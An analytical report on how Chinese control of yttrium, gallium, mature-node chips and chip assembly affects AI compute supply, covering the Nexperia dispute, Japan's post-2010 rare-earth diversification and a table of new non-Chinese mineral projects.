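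If the factory can't buy the powder at all, it loses the chamber's output unless other machines have spare time. A chamber that etches ten wafers an hour does 240 etching steps a day, enough for 2.4 finished wafers worth $36,000. Over the three weeks that one coating lasts, that adds up to 50 finished wafers worth $750,000. The powder for that coating used to cost $20. To avoid losing the output, the factory would pay far more than $1,000 a kilogram.

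How much output a shortage destroys depends on how easily the factory can manage with less. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is close to zero when a process needs its inputs in fixed proportions. Let a be the input's share of cost and x the fraction of its normal supply that remains. In the standard formula, with every other input unchanged, output as a fraction of normal is

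Q = [(1 − a) + a × x^r]^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ.

If an input makes up a thousandth of the cost and its supply falls by 90 per cent, output falls by 0.9 per cent when σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.5, but by nearly 80 per cent when σ is 0.1. With σ at 0.1 and only half the supply gone, output falls by less than 5 per cent, so a partial shortage can look harmless even when a deeper one would cut output sharply. This is a reason not to be too reassured by normal chip production in 2026.

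Akimitsu cites research by Barrot and Sauvagnat that supports the argument. They found that natural disasters at suppliers cause large losses for customers, mostly when the input is specific and hard to replace.

Advanced chip factories need relatively little yttrium. The factory in the example uses 40 grams of yttrium oxide per finished wafer, so a million advanced wafers would need 40 tonnes. Japan still imported 294 tonnes in the first nine months of 2026. Jet-engine makers and factories making older chips would compete for this supply, but a government that rationed yttrium could keep advanced factories supplied with a modest part of what Japan still receives, as long as some was arriving or in stock.

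### New chips and installed chips

Running an accelerator uses up no gallium, germanium or rare earths, so a cut-off would affect a working data centre only through spare parts. Power supplies, fans, disk drives and optical modules fail from time to time, but operators keep spares, can take parts from older servers, and can often fit a part made without the missing mineral.

If a cut-off stopped all production of new accelerators and 5 per cent of the installed ones went out of service each year, operators would still have 86 per cent of their chips after three years. But if they had planned to double their fleet every year, they would have only about a ninth of the capacity they expected. The cut-off would do great harm to a company trying to build bigger AI systems, and much less to one that only wants to keep serving its current customers.

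New production wouldn't stop immediately either. An advanced wafer spends around three months in the factory, so chips would keep coming out for some time after the last wafer went in. Equipment makers would probably run short before chip factories, because every new machine needs a full set of coatings, lenses and magnets, while a working machine needs only replacements. Companies building new factories would wait longer for tools. Existing factories would then use up their spare parts, prioritize their most valuable products, and only after that stop machines. AI processors are among the most valuable, so older chips would lose capacity first.

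### The dispute over exposure

Jacobs quotes an unnamed semiconductor executive who rated the severity of the yttrium shortage in late 2025 as nine out of ten, because of its effect on production schedules. Richard Thurston, chief executive of Great Lakes Semiconductor, was more measured. He expected longer lead times and higher costs even without immediate factory shutdowns, and said that shortages would "increasingly become a real chokepoint".

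The Financial Times report that Japan was months from running out of yttrium also relied on unnamed people. One of them, a Japanese official, warned of a systemic risk to the world economy, according to the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal. The South Korean news agency Newspim reported that Gracelin Baskaran, who runs the critical minerals programme at CSIS, called Japan's alarm justified, but she was speaking about Japan as a whole, not about chip factories in particular.

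Much of the other evidence of shortage is also anonymous. For its February 2026 report, Reuters spoke to two American officials and 14 company executives and staff, traders and analysts, and named only the analysts it quoted. Companies that need Chinese licences have good reason to stay anonymous. But suppliers also gain when their customers and governments believe a shortage is serious, and readers can't check how much stock any supplier has left.

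Lux Research's *Rare Earth Supply and Data Center Growth*, however, concludes that mineral shortages will not hinder new data centres. Lux, a consultancy, assumed that data-centre capacity would double to 240 gigawatts by 2030 and estimated the minerals in the computing equipment of a 100-megawatt site. It found that data centres would need 10 per cent or less of annual world production of nearly all the materials. It estimates that they use about 30 tonnes of silicon per gigawatt of capacity, compared with 5,500 tonnes per gigawatt for solar panels. Lux expects local opposition and slow grid connections to cause more delay than minerals.

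The Lux estimate is weaker evidence than it looks. Lux drew on company presentations and third-party reports, left out electrical and structural equipment, and published only a summary. It also compared demand with world production, including China's. Ten per cent of world output is easy to supply if all countries trade freely, but for gallium it would be about 90 tonnes, ten times the combined output of every country except China. The estimate also leaves out the yttrium in etching machines, which never enters a data centre.

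Lux's larger point, that data centres need small amounts and can pay well for them, is right, and the history of chipmaking provides better evidence for it. Before 2022 Russia and Ukraine supplied much of the world's neon, a gas used in the lasers that print chips. Russia's invasion cut off as much as 40 to 50 per cent of global supply, according to CSIS. Major chipmakers avoided serious disruption by using their reserves and adjusting their lasers to use less gas. Prices soared but were almost back to normal a year later. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of hydrogen fluoride, an etching chemical, to South Korea, and Korean chipmakers replaced the Japanese supply with domestic production and other imports.

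Both cases are encouraging, but neither is quite like yttrium. Producers can extract neon from air anywhere, and many countries make hydrogen fluoride. In the Korean case, China was one of the main replacement suppliers. CSIS notes that experts had doubts about the quality of the Korean product and that chipmakers are reluctant to buy from suppliers they haven't tested. For coating powder, a chipmaker would need a new source that is pure enough and already approved, and nearly all the heavy rare-earth refineries that could supply the raw material are in China.

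Estimates of the total economic damage also vary widely. *From Mine to Microchip* says the USGS calculated that losing 30 per cent of gallium supply could cost the United States $602 billion, nearly 200 times the loss in the USGS's published model of a complete Chinese cut-off. The larger figure probably counts the whole output of industries that use chips, as if they could produce nothing without them. The smaller one is closer to the actual effect of the 2023 and 2024 controls. Neither is much use for estimating the effect on AI accelerators, which use little gallium and depend more heavily on yttrium.

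## What leverage do older chips and chip assembly give China?

Older chips and chip assembly give China leverage over carmakers and other manufacturers, but little over AI compute so far. China makes about a third of the world's mature-node chips, which come from older processes, usually 28 nanometres or larger. It also does roughly a third of ordinary chip assembly. Factories in other countries do the same work, whereas little gallium is refined outside China. Most packaging for AI accelerators happens in Taiwan.

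Even so, China can use a holding like this to do damage quickly. In October 2025 it stopped exports from one company's packaging plant in Dongguan, and within four weeks a Honda factory in Mexico had halted production.

### How much older-chip capacity does China have?

The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026) cites an estimate by TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, that China produced 34 per cent of the world's mature-node chips in 2024. It adds that China could pass 38 per cent by 2030. Mature-node chips made up 88 per cent of the chips sold worldwide in 2023 but only 40 per cent of sales by value, because most are cheap.

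The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which handles American trade disputes, gave a much higher forecast in December 2024, when it began investigating China's chip policies. According to Thompson Hine's *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigation on China's Targeting of the Semiconductor Industry* (2024), a law firm's summary, USTR projected that China would have about half of the world's capacity for foundational logic chips by 2029. ("Foundational" is another word for mature-node.)

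The two forecasts probably don't describe the same thing. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors* projected that China would build almost half of new mature-node capacity over three to five years. If China starts at 34 per cent and builds half of everything new, its share would reach 38 per cent once world capacity had grown by a third, and would stay below 50 per cent however much capacity grew. The higher forecast could therefore be right only if it covers a narrower category, such as logic chips without analogue and power chips, or if factories outside China close. For older chips as a whole, the lower forecast looks better supported.

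China's growth in older chips hasn't yet meant decline elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service reports that China's share of the market for chips between 28 and 65 nanometres rose from 18 per cent in 2020 to 31.5 per cent in 2023, while world mature-node capacity grew by 41.6 per cent. If both figures refer to the same chips and to capacity, then for every 100 units of world capacity in 2020, China's capacity grew from 18 units to about 45 and the rest of the world's from 82 to 97. Silverado Policy Accelerator, an American think tank, says in its *Written Testimony USTR Initiation Section 301 Investigation* that China is on track to install three times as much foundational capacity in 2024–2027 as any other country.

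Foreign firms own some of the capacity in China, including chip factories run by Samsung, TSMC and Texas Instruments. The Chinese government can stop exports from any of these factories at its ports, so location matters more than ownership for a cut-off. Ownership matters more for prices, since a Korean owner has no reason to sell at a loss to meet a Chinese industrial target. Published figures for China's share often don't make clear whether they count factories by location or by owner.

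Figures for Chinese-owned firms alone are lower. The industry association SEMI forecast that Chinese companies would have 22 per cent of the world's 8-inch wafer capacity in 2026, or 1.7 million of 7.7 million wafers a month, according to a Nikkei report relayed by 快科技's *全球十大晶圆厂中国占3席* (2026). The 8-inch wafer is an older format still used for many power chips. Chinese firms are now expanding mostly in 12-inch wafers, so the 8-inch figure somewhat understates their position.

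China's share is smallest when measured by revenue. The three largest Chinese-owned foundries (SMIC, Hua Hong and Nexchip), which make chips to other firms' designs, took 8.5 per cent of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, down from 9.7 per cent in 2022. These figures come from TrendForce data reported by the Taiwanese news site udn in *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準*. TSMC took 72.5 per cent, mostly from advanced chips. Excluding TSMC, the three Chinese firms have about 31 per cent of the remaining revenue, close to the 34 per cent estimate for mature-node production. This is a rough check, because TSMC also sells older chips and Samsung sells mostly advanced ones, but it suggests that the falling revenue share reflects the boom in AI processors more than any weakness in China's older-chip business.

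Chinese foundries sell most of their older chips to customers in China. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) found that these foundries ran at full capacity and raised prices in the first half of 2026, largely because Chinese customers were buying Chinese wafers. Customers in China accounted for more than 80 per cent of SMIC's revenue in 2025, according to its accounts. Many of those chips leave the country inside phones, appliances and power supplies, so export figures for chips alone understate how widely foreigners use them.

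### Subsidies, prices and the exit of rivals

The Chinese state has announced more than $150 billion in funding for chips, according to the Congressional Research Service. Such funding has a large effect on chipmaking because the factory accounts for most of the cost of a wafer.

Suppose a factory costs $4.8 billion, runs for ten years and makes 40,000 wafers a month. Each wafer has to cover $1,000 of the building cost. If silicon, chemicals, power and labour add $900, the full cost is $1,900, and a market price of $2,000 leaves a profit of $100 a wafer. Suppose a provincial government then pays for half of a rival factory. The rival's full cost is $1,400 a wafer, so it can charge $1,800 and still make $400.

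At $1,800 a wafer, an unsubsidised company will keep an existing factory open, because each wafer brings in twice its running cost, but it won't build another, because the new factory would lose $100 on every wafer. Subsidies therefore stop foreign companies from building new factories long before they force existing ones to close. Dependence grows later, as the old factories wear out or their owners find a better use for them.

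Some American chip suppliers told the Bureau of Industry and Security that no foundry outside China would take certain orders, partly because there was too little commercial incentive to make those chips elsewhere. Where suppliers could compare prices, 72 per cent of wafers were cheaper at the Chinese-owned foundry, and the median price was 10 per cent lower.

Subsidised firms can lose money too. If the subsidised factory in the example runs at half capacity, its building cost per wafer doubles from $500 to $1,000 and its full cost rises to $1,900, so it loses $100 on every wafer it sells at $1,800. *CanSemi IPO exposes strains in China's mature-node chip push* (Wang, 2026) describes a Guangzhou foundry that sought a stock-market listing despite persistent losses and negative gross margins, meaning its chips cost more to make than they sold for. A local government may accept such losses for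 years, but it can't accept them at every foundry indefinitely.

Then the AI boom raised demand for 8-inch production, because AI servers need a lot of power chips. Supply was falling at the same time. TSMC and Samsung began cutting 8-inch production in the second half of 2025, and TrendForce's *Rising AI-Driven Demand for Power ICs and Capacity Cuts* (2026) projected that world 8-inch capacity would shrink by 2.4 per cent in 2026. In May TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs Set Stage* (2026) forecast that the ten largest foundries would use nearly 90 per cent of their 8-inch capacity on average over the year, compared with around 80 per cent in 2025, a figure from the longer text on the trade site I-Connect007. By the end of June foundries had raised 8-inch prices by 5 to 15 per cent on average. *Second-tier foundries' repair rally lifts margins back to 30%* (Chen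 and Chen, 2026) reported a recovery in profits at the smaller foundries.

TSMC and Samsung are leaving older chips because advanced chips and advanced packaging earn more, and prices for older chips are rising, so Chinese underpricing alone doesn't seem to explain their exit. But the effect on dependence may be much the same as if Chinese firms had undercut them, because TrendForce expects some of the orders they give up to go to Chinese foundries. TrendForce's *AI Component Capacity Squeeze and Foundry Output Cuts* (2026) forecasts that prices will keep rising into 2027. High prices give Taiwanese, European and American firms a reason they didn't have in 2024 to keep their older factories running, and perhaps to build new ones.

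### What American investigators found

In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security began asking American companies where their older chips came from. Its survey covered 22 chip suppliers and 97 companies that put chips into products. Those 97 companies, with combined revenue of nearly $3 trillion, accounted for more than a sixth of world chip sales by value in 2023.

Some 44 per cent of them couldn't tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese-owned foundries, 38 per cent knew that they did, and only 17 per cent could say that they didn't. A chip's casing usually doesn't show which factory made it, and distributors often can't say either.

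The bureau estimated from survey responses that about two-thirds of the products, measured by revenue, contained at least one chip from a Chinese-owned foundry. Including foreign-owned factories in China raises this to 84 per cent. Yet these foundries supplied only 2.8 per cent of the chips, and 1.3 per cent by value. An average car in the survey had over 1,700 chips, so 2.8 per cent would be about 48. A carmaker can probably replace these cheap chips eventually, but it can't ship the car while any of them is missing.

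Three large companies accounted for 80 per cent of the Chinese chips that the survey identified, so the average depends heavily on their answers. The survey covered American industry, so it would also have missed many of the chips in goods that Chinese brands sell to Americans.

It also recorded only where the wafer was made. A chip made in Germany and packaged in China would not appear as Chinese, although China can block its export. The Nexperia dispute a year later involved this kind of chip.

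The suppliers' answers are more useful for judging leverage. Chinese-owned foundries made less than 2 per cent of the chips these suppliers sold. For 31 per cent of those foundries' chips, the supplier said no other foundry was available. If the chips with no alternative are worth about as much as the others, they make up roughly 0.6 per cent of the suppliers' sales. Analogue chips, which include many power-management parts, made up 58 per cent of what the suppliers ordered from Chinese foundries.

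USTR instead investigated whether China's policies were unfair to American firms. It acted under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States impose tariffs in response to foreign practices it finds unreasonable. USTR's *Notice of Action* (2025), dated 23 December, says that China has issued more than 100 industrial plans for the chip sector over 25 years. The last published targets were 56 per cent of international sales and 80 per cent of sales in China. USTR concluded that China directs its companies towards these targets, displaces foreign competitors, and creates dependencies that it has already exploited with gallium and germanium.

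USTR bases its finding about exploitation on minerals. Its notice gives no example of China withholding older chips, although the Nexperia dispute had begun almost three months earlier. China's targets don't show that its policy works, and SMIC, Hua Hong and Nexchip together have less than a tenth of world foundry revenue.

USTR then set the new tariff at 0 per cent. The rate will rise on 23 June 2027, and USTR must announce the increase at least 30 days before. The new tariff adds to an existing 50 per cent tariff on Chinese chips from an earlier case. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, starting at zero avoided disrupting the truce with China and lets the president set the rate based on how talks go. Zawya's *US delays announcement of China chip tariffs until 2027* reports that China's embassy in Washington objected to any tariffs.

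Whatever the rate, the tariff will miss most of the chips in the survey. It applies only to chips imported on their own, so an American company that buys a Chinese power supply pays no chip tariff on the parts inside. American customs officials have also generally treated the country of packaging as a chip's origin, so an SMIC chip packaged in Malaysia can enter as Malaysian, while a German chip packaged in Dongguan counts as Chinese. The Congressional Research Service lists tariffs on embedded Chinese chips as an option for Congress, but a company that doesn't know where its chips come from would struggle to declare them.

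A procurement rule may have more effect. From December 2027, American government agencies can't buy products containing chips from certain Chinese firms. This will force government suppliers to trace their chips, which the survey suggests few can do today.

### Which older chips does an AI server need?

An AI server contains far more older chips than advanced ones. Many of the older chips handle power. An accelerator that draws 1,000 watts at 0.8 volts needs a current of 1,250 amperes. A single power chip can supply perhaps 50 amperes, so the board needs about 25 of them around each accelerator, plus controllers to coordinate them. Other older chips monitor temperatures, start the server and pass signals between boards.

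| Part | What it does | Typical process | Makers outside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-management chips and power transistors | Lower the voltage and control the current | Mostly 8-inch wafers, well above 28 nm | Infineon, Texas Instruments, Monolithic Power Systems, Renesas |
| Silicon interposer | Carries the wiring between processor and memory | 65 or 55 nm | TSMC, UMC, GlobalFoundries |
| Field-programmable gate array (FPGA) | Logic that engineers can rewire after manufacture, often for control tasks | 40 or 28 nm | AMD, Altera, Lattice |
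| Board management controller | Lets operators monitor and restart the server remotely | Often 40 or 28 nm | Aspeed, Nuvoton |

Of the parts made on older processes, the interposer is the closest to the accelerator. It is a thin slab of silicon under the processor and its memory that connects them with thousands of wires. These wires are wide by the standards of modern chips, so a 65-nanometre process is good enough. udn, citing TrendForce, lists interposers and power chips among the products that foundries now favour over cheaper ones such as image sensors and display drivers. *TSMC-GF deal moves mature nodes into AI packaging* (Liang, 2026) describes a growing market in which older factories make interposers and built-in capacitors for advanced packages, and a deal between TSMC and the American foundry GlobalFoundries to serve it. Both companies are outside China, so this use of older processes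 doesn't add to Chinese leverage.

The supply of power chips is less secure. Chinese firms make them, and foreign designers order some from Chinese foundries. Monolithic Power Systems, an American supplier of power chips for AI servers, has long tested chips in Chengdu. The market was already tight in June 2026, when *Beyond GPUs* (Chen, 2026) reported price rises at Infineon, Texas Instruments and the Chinese firm Yangjie.

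By a rough calculation, factories elsewhere could replace the 8-inch chip supply lost to a complete Chinese export ban, but with little capacity to spare. Chinese firms have 22 per cent of world 8-inch capacity. If they export a fifth of what they make, as SMIC's customer mix suggests, a ban would remove about 4.4 per cent of world supply. Factories elsewhere have the other 78 per cent of capacity, and if they use 90 per cent of it, their idle lines could make about 7.8 per cent of world supply. A few more years of closures outside China would leave too little spare capacity to cover a ban. The calculation also ignores foreign-owned factories in China, the chips inside Chinese-made equipment, and the months that a customer needs to approve a different part.

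In a shortage, AI companies could outbid most other buyers, as they could for gallium and yttrium, so the danger would be a part that nobody can supply at any price. That is unlikely to happen soon with server power chips, because several firms on three continents make them.

### Assembly, memory and advanced packaging

Chip assembly plants grind finished wafers thin, saw them into chips, glue each chip to a metal frame or a small circuit board, connect it with fine wires or solder, seal it in plastic, and test it. These plants are cheaper to build than wafer factories and need more labour, so chip companies moved the work to Asia decades ago.

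A 2021 study by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's lobby group, and Boston Consulting Group put China's share of world assembly and test at 38 per cent. A later study by the same two organisations put it at about 30 per cent for 2022, though part of the drop may come from a change of method. Taiwan was second both times, with a little over a quarter, and Malaysia is another large centre. China's share is similar when measured by ownership. Among the ten largest contract assembly firms in TrendForce's 2024 ranking, Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu had just under 30 per cent of the revenue, while ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States together had about 60 per cent.

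Tongfu has a direct link to AI servers through its work for the American chip designer AMD. In 2016 Tongfu bought 85 per cent of two AMD assembly plants, one in Suzhou and one in Penang, Malaysia, and it has packaged AMD processors since. These are mostly ordinary processors for PCs and servers. Every AI server needs a few ordinary processors beside its accelerators, but Intel and others sell alternatives, and AMD can use ASE for packaging.

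Plants in China package a substantial amount of the world's memory chips, though no reliable public total exists. Samsung packages memory in Suzhou, SK Hynix in Chongqing and Micron in Xi'an. Samsung also makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes working memory (DRAM) in Wuxi. All three also package memory in other countries.

Accelerators instead use high-bandwidth memory, which SK Hynix and Samsung stack in South Korea and Micron stacks mainly in Taiwan. American export controls have restricted its sale to China since December 2024. Stopping exports from the memory plants in China would therefore raise the cost of an AI server's ordinary memory and storage, and might delay the server, but would hardly affect the accelerator.

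TSMC's main method of advanced packaging places the processor and several memory stacks on an interposer, joins them through tens of thousands of tiny solder bumps, fills the gaps with resin, and mounts the assembly on a circuit board. If one processor and eight memory stacks each have a 99 per cent chance of bonding correctly, only 91 per cent of the packages work. Raising that chance to 99.9 per cent brings the share of working packages to 99 per cent. Each failure wastes a processor and eight expensive memory stacks. The difference in bonding success comes largely from experience, so customers are reluctant to switch suppliers.

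TSMC does about 90 per cent of this work for accelerators, by Akimitsu's figures. It has so many orders that some are going to other firms, according to Zeng (2026) of the research firm IDC. ASE, which is Taiwanese, and Amkor, which is American, are best placed to take those orders. Chinese packaging firms are developing similar methods and have customers among China's own AI chip designers, but they have no leverage over the supply of accelerators elsewhere.

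### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia makes some of the simplest chips. Its diodes and transistors cost a few cents each, and it sells over 100 billion parts a year, many of them to carmakers. The company is based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands and used to be part of the Dutch chipmaker NXP. The Chinese electronics company Wingtech took it over in 2019.

Nexperia made most of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester. About 70 per cent of the chips made in Europe then went to China for packaging, mainly to the company's own plant in Dongguan, according to press reports at the time. Nexperia also had smaller packaging plants in Malaysia and the Philippines.

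On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 emergency law to bar Nexperia from making major changes without government approval, in order to prevent it from moving its operations to China. Cybernews' *Nexperia takes Wingtech and founder to court over alleged $2B damages* says the government cited "serious governance shortcomings" and a threat to technological knowledge in Europe. Dutch authorities accused Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder and Nexperia's chief executive, of a conflict of interest. In early October an Amsterdam court suspended him and transferred control of Wingtech's Nexperia shares to others.

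MOFCOM responded on 4 October by barring Nexperia's Chinese arm and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished parts and components made in China. The ban didn't cover the European wafer factories, but carmakers can't use the chips made there until they are packaged.

Honda stopped its plant in Celaya, Mexico, on 28 October and cut output in the United States and Canada. Nissan made smaller cuts in Japan. Volkswagen warned that it might have to stop some production, and the parts maker Bosch put some German workers on shorter hours. Other companies make parts equivalent to Nexperia's, but they couldn't suddenly make billions more, and a carmaker has to approve each replacement. Press reports named carmakers and their suppliers as the companies in trouble, not makers of AI servers.

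Nexperia's Dutch managers then stopped sending wafers to Dongguan on 26 October, saying that the Chinese arm hadn't paid. For a few days, each side withheld a different half of the production process. After President Trump and President Xi met on 30 October, MOFCOM began to exempt civilian orders from the ban. The Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it.

The dispute within the company continued after the governments' dispute ended. Honda paused production again in Japan and China around the New Year because of chip shortages. The Dutch minister withdrew his own order, but the court's measures stayed in place, so Cybernews's statement that the Dutch government returned control of Nexperia to China in November 2025 is misleading. *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*, a Reuters report published by The Standard in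 November 2026, describes a company still split along national lines, with Wingtech stripped of control by a Dutch court.

Since then the two halves have fought mostly through courts in their own countries. Wingtech sued Nexperia for 8 billion yuan in May 2026, according to The Standard's *Wingtech says it will appeal Dutch court's order in Nexperia dispute*. Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia's China Assets Amid Control Battle* reported on 1 September that a Dongguan court had frozen about 2.1 billion yuan ($300 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and others at Wingtech's request.

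In early November Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese Nexperia companies in Amsterdam for $2 billion, claiming they had set up a competing supply chain in China (Li 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). Wingtech rejects the allegations. According to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, the court-appointed managers had proposed a settlement in which Wingtech would keep the Chinese operations and outside investors would take majority control of everything else. Wingtech refused and called the plan an expropriation.

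In the latest ruling, on 11 November 2026, the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw certain claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the order has no legal effect in China. Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* reported on 16 November that Wingtech's shares had lost more than 70 per cent of their value over the year.

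China's export ban got the Dutch minister to step back, but it didn't give Wingtech back control of Nexperia. The ban may also have used up China's leverage. If Nexperia's Chinese arm has set up a separate supply chain, as alleged, it no longer needs European wafers. The European arm has a strong reason to move its chip packaging from Dongguan to other countries, where MOFCOM can't block exports.

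### Which holding is a chokepoint?

None of China's holdings in older chips or chip assembly is a chokepoint for AI compute today. Nexperia's Dongguan plant was a chokepoint for carmakers for several weeks in 2025, because customers had approved Nexperia's parts and most of those parts passed through that one site. China's share of world assembly had little to do with it. Other plants like it probably exist, but the survey of American chip buyers couldn't have found them because it recorded only where wafers were made, not where chips were packaged.

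Power chips are the most likely to become a chokepoint that matters for AI. Chinese foundries are adding capacity while TSMC and Samsung give it up, AI servers are raising demand, and some American designers already have no other foundry for certain analogue parts. The most useful warning sign would be a growing number of parts that designers can get made only in China, even if China's overall share stayed near a third. If Infineon, Texas Instruments and the Taiwanese foundries keep their older factories, China will remain a large supplier of power chips that buyers can do without.

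China has only a large share of the rest of the older-chip and assembly markets. It makes many ordinary older chips but sells most of them at home, and it assembles a third of the world's chips in competition with Taiwan, Malaysia and others. A general Chinese export ban would cause expensive shortages in cars, appliances and industrial equipment, but it would also hurt China's own electronics exports if other governments retaliated.

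Advanced packaging is a true chokepoint, but TSMC controls it, and MOFCOM can't refuse a licence for a package made in Taiwan. China could disrupt the supply only by threatening Taiwan with a blockade or an attack, which would also stop the fabrication of most of the world's leading-edge chips.

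## How long would it take to replace Chinese supply?

After its 2010 dispute with China, Japan needed about two years to get its first large shipments of rare earths from outside China, and almost fifteen to get its first dysprosium from outside China. Most of the projects that would supply yttrium, the mineral chip factories can least do without, are due in 2028 or later. Whether that is soon enough depends on how much stock buyers hold and how far they can cut their use.

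### Japan after 2010

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with two Japanese coastguard vessels near islands that both countries claim, and Japan arrested the captain. Japanese importers then found that they couldn't get rare earths out of Chinese ports. China denied imposing an embargo, and scholars still disagree about whether it did, partly because Japan's import totals show no clear break. *Politics, markets, and rare commodities* (Vekasi 2018) reports a survey that Japan's trade ministry carried out that October. All 31 respondents that traded in rare earths described some difficulty, and 45 per cent said that goods were stuck at Chinese customs. Prices rose tenfold within a year.

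Within a month, Japan's government put together a ¥100 billion (about $1.2 billion) package for lower use, substitutes, recycling, foreign mines and stockpiles, according to the World Economic Forum's *How Japan solved its rare earth minerals dependency issue* (2023). Vekasi counts 160 projects that qualified for subsidies. Of these, 65 aimed to use less or find substitutes, 62 were for recycling, 26 for trials and assessments, and only seven for new sources. Japan now uses about half the rare earths it used then, though some of that drop must come from factories that left the country.

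The most important new source was Lynas, an Australian company with a mine in Western Australia and an unfinished refinery in Malaysia. Lynas was short of money, and in 2011 JOGMEC, the Japanese state agency for mineral supply, and the trading company Sojitz provided $250 million in loans and equity. Local opposition and court cases over radioactive waste delayed the refinery for months, but Sojitz received its first large shipments in 2012 (Davis 2025, *How Japan built a rare-earth supply chain without China*). This took only two years because Lynas already had the ore and the plans.

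China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from around 90 per cent to below 60 per cent in 2012. Knowledge at Wharton warned at the time that most of the rest still originated in China and arrived through countries such as France and Vietnam. The official share then hardly moved, and was 58 per cent in early 2020, when Tokyo set a target of 50 per cent or less by 2025 (Hanafusa 2020, *Japan to pour investment into non-China rare earth projects*). TrendForce's *Japan Reportedly Develops Tech to Cut Heavy Rare Earth Use* puts China's share of rare-earth metals alone, without compounds, at about 50 per cent in 2018 and 63 per cent in 2024. Japan still bought all its heavy rare earths from China. Lynas produced its first dysprosium, a heavy rare earth, only in May 2025.

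Vekasi also tested what caused the diversification, using monthly trade data from 2005 to 2014 and controlling for prices and for China's export quotas, which tightened in the same year as the dispute. Japan's imports became significantly more diverse after September 2010. The same model found no such effect in American data, although American buyers faced the same quotas. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the embargo from everything else that began in late 2010, but the American result makes it plausible that a country invests seriously only after it has been targeted.

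The shortages of 2026 show that diversification protected Japan less than earlier assessments suggested, at least for heavy rare earths. Vekasi had concluded that Japan had largely removed the threat, and the 2023 World Economic Forum article suggested that diversification had arguably protected the country from another embargo. Vekasi's data couldn't have shown the problem, because Japanese customs statistics lump most of the seventeen elements together, and a country can replace a third of its rare earths by weight without replacing any of its dysprosium.

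Meanwhile, Japan's three largest magnet makers, Proterial, Shin-Etsu and TDK, moved some production to China for reliable supply and some to Vietnam for cheaper labour, though they kept a good deal in Japan, according to the NZ Herald. China's export quotas kept rare earths cheaper and easier to get inside China than outside, and a company with a plant in China avoided the quotas altogether. Rhodium Group blames Japan's own effort to cut its dependence for speeding up the move. The quotas seem a simpler explanation, since they gave companies the same incentive and began five years before Japan's programme.

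President Trump has said that the United States will need about a year to secure ample supplies. Nothing in Japan's experience supports that.

### Which projects are real?

The table lists the main projects as of late 2026. It isn't complete, and the two germanium entries are based on press reports from when the companies announced the projects.

| Material | Owner and place | Capacity | Start | State support | Status |
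|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dysprosium, terbium, samarium | Lynas, Gebeng, Malaysia | Small so far | May 2025 to March 2026 | Japanese finance and purchases | Operating |
| Mixed rare earths, including heavy ones | USA Rare Earth, Serra Verde, Brazil | 4,000 t a year by mid-2027 | October 2026 | 15-year purchase by a US-funded company | Operating, but doesn't separate the elements |
| Yttrium | Lynas, Gebeng, Malaysia | – | 2028 | Japanese purchases | Planned |
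| Yttrium | USA Rare Earth, Colorado | Demonstration scale | November 2026 | Up to $1.6 billion for the whole company | Sending first batches for testing |
| Yttrium and other heavy rare earths | USA Rare Earth, Round Top, Texas | – | Late 2028 | As above | Planned |
| Yttrium | Solvay, France, with Brazilian material from Viridis | – | Material ships from 2028 | – | Contract signed |
| Magnets | USA Rare Earth, Oklahoma | 600 t a year by end of 2026, then 1,200 t | March 2026 | As above | Operating |
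| Magnets | MP Materials, Texas | – | Already started | Pentagon investment and price floor | Operating |
| Magnets | Lynas and JS Link, Kuantan, Malaysia | – | – | – | Announced July 2026 |
| Gallium | Alcoa and Sojitz, Wagerup, Australia | 100 t a year | Construction began August 2026 | US, Japanese and Australian governments | Under construction |
| Germanium | Korea Zinc, Tennessee | By-product of zinc | 2029 | US government stake | Announced December 2025 |
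| Germanium | STL, DR Congo, for refining by Umicore in Belgium | By-product of old slag | Late 2024 | STL is state-owned | Operating |

Given the permit and cost problems described below, 2028 looks like a safer date for Lynas's yttrium than late 2027. In April 2026 the company's chief operating officer promised a "full suite" of heavy rare earths by late 2027, according to Malay Mail's *Malaysia’s rare-earth crown* (2026). A month earlier, Lynas had promised an initial six, including yttrium, within two years, which means by early 2028 (NS Energy's *Lynas announces first Samarium oxide output in Malaysia* lists them). In October the president of Sojitz said that supply would increase in the second half of 2027 at the earliest. Wang's Guancha article on yttrium prices gives 2028 as Lynas's own plan.

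On 9 November 2026 USA Rare Earth announced the first American yttrium deliveries, a shipment of yttrium oxide from its Colorado plant, Wang reports. Customers are using it for preliminary tests, and the company still has to adjust the process and get the product certified. The plant exists to test methods for a later factory, according to USA Rare Earth (2026), which also said in June that it would publish the feasibility study for its Texas mine only in early 2027. Without a finished study, the mine could easily miss a late-2028 start.

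In April USA Rare Earth (2026) announced the first commercial yttrium metal from its British subsidiary, but this is further from chipmaking than it sounds. The metal is 99 to 99.5 per cent pure, while one Chinese maker of coating powder for etching machines starts from oxide that is 99.999 per cent pure. The subsidiary also relies on others to separate the oxide it turns into metal.

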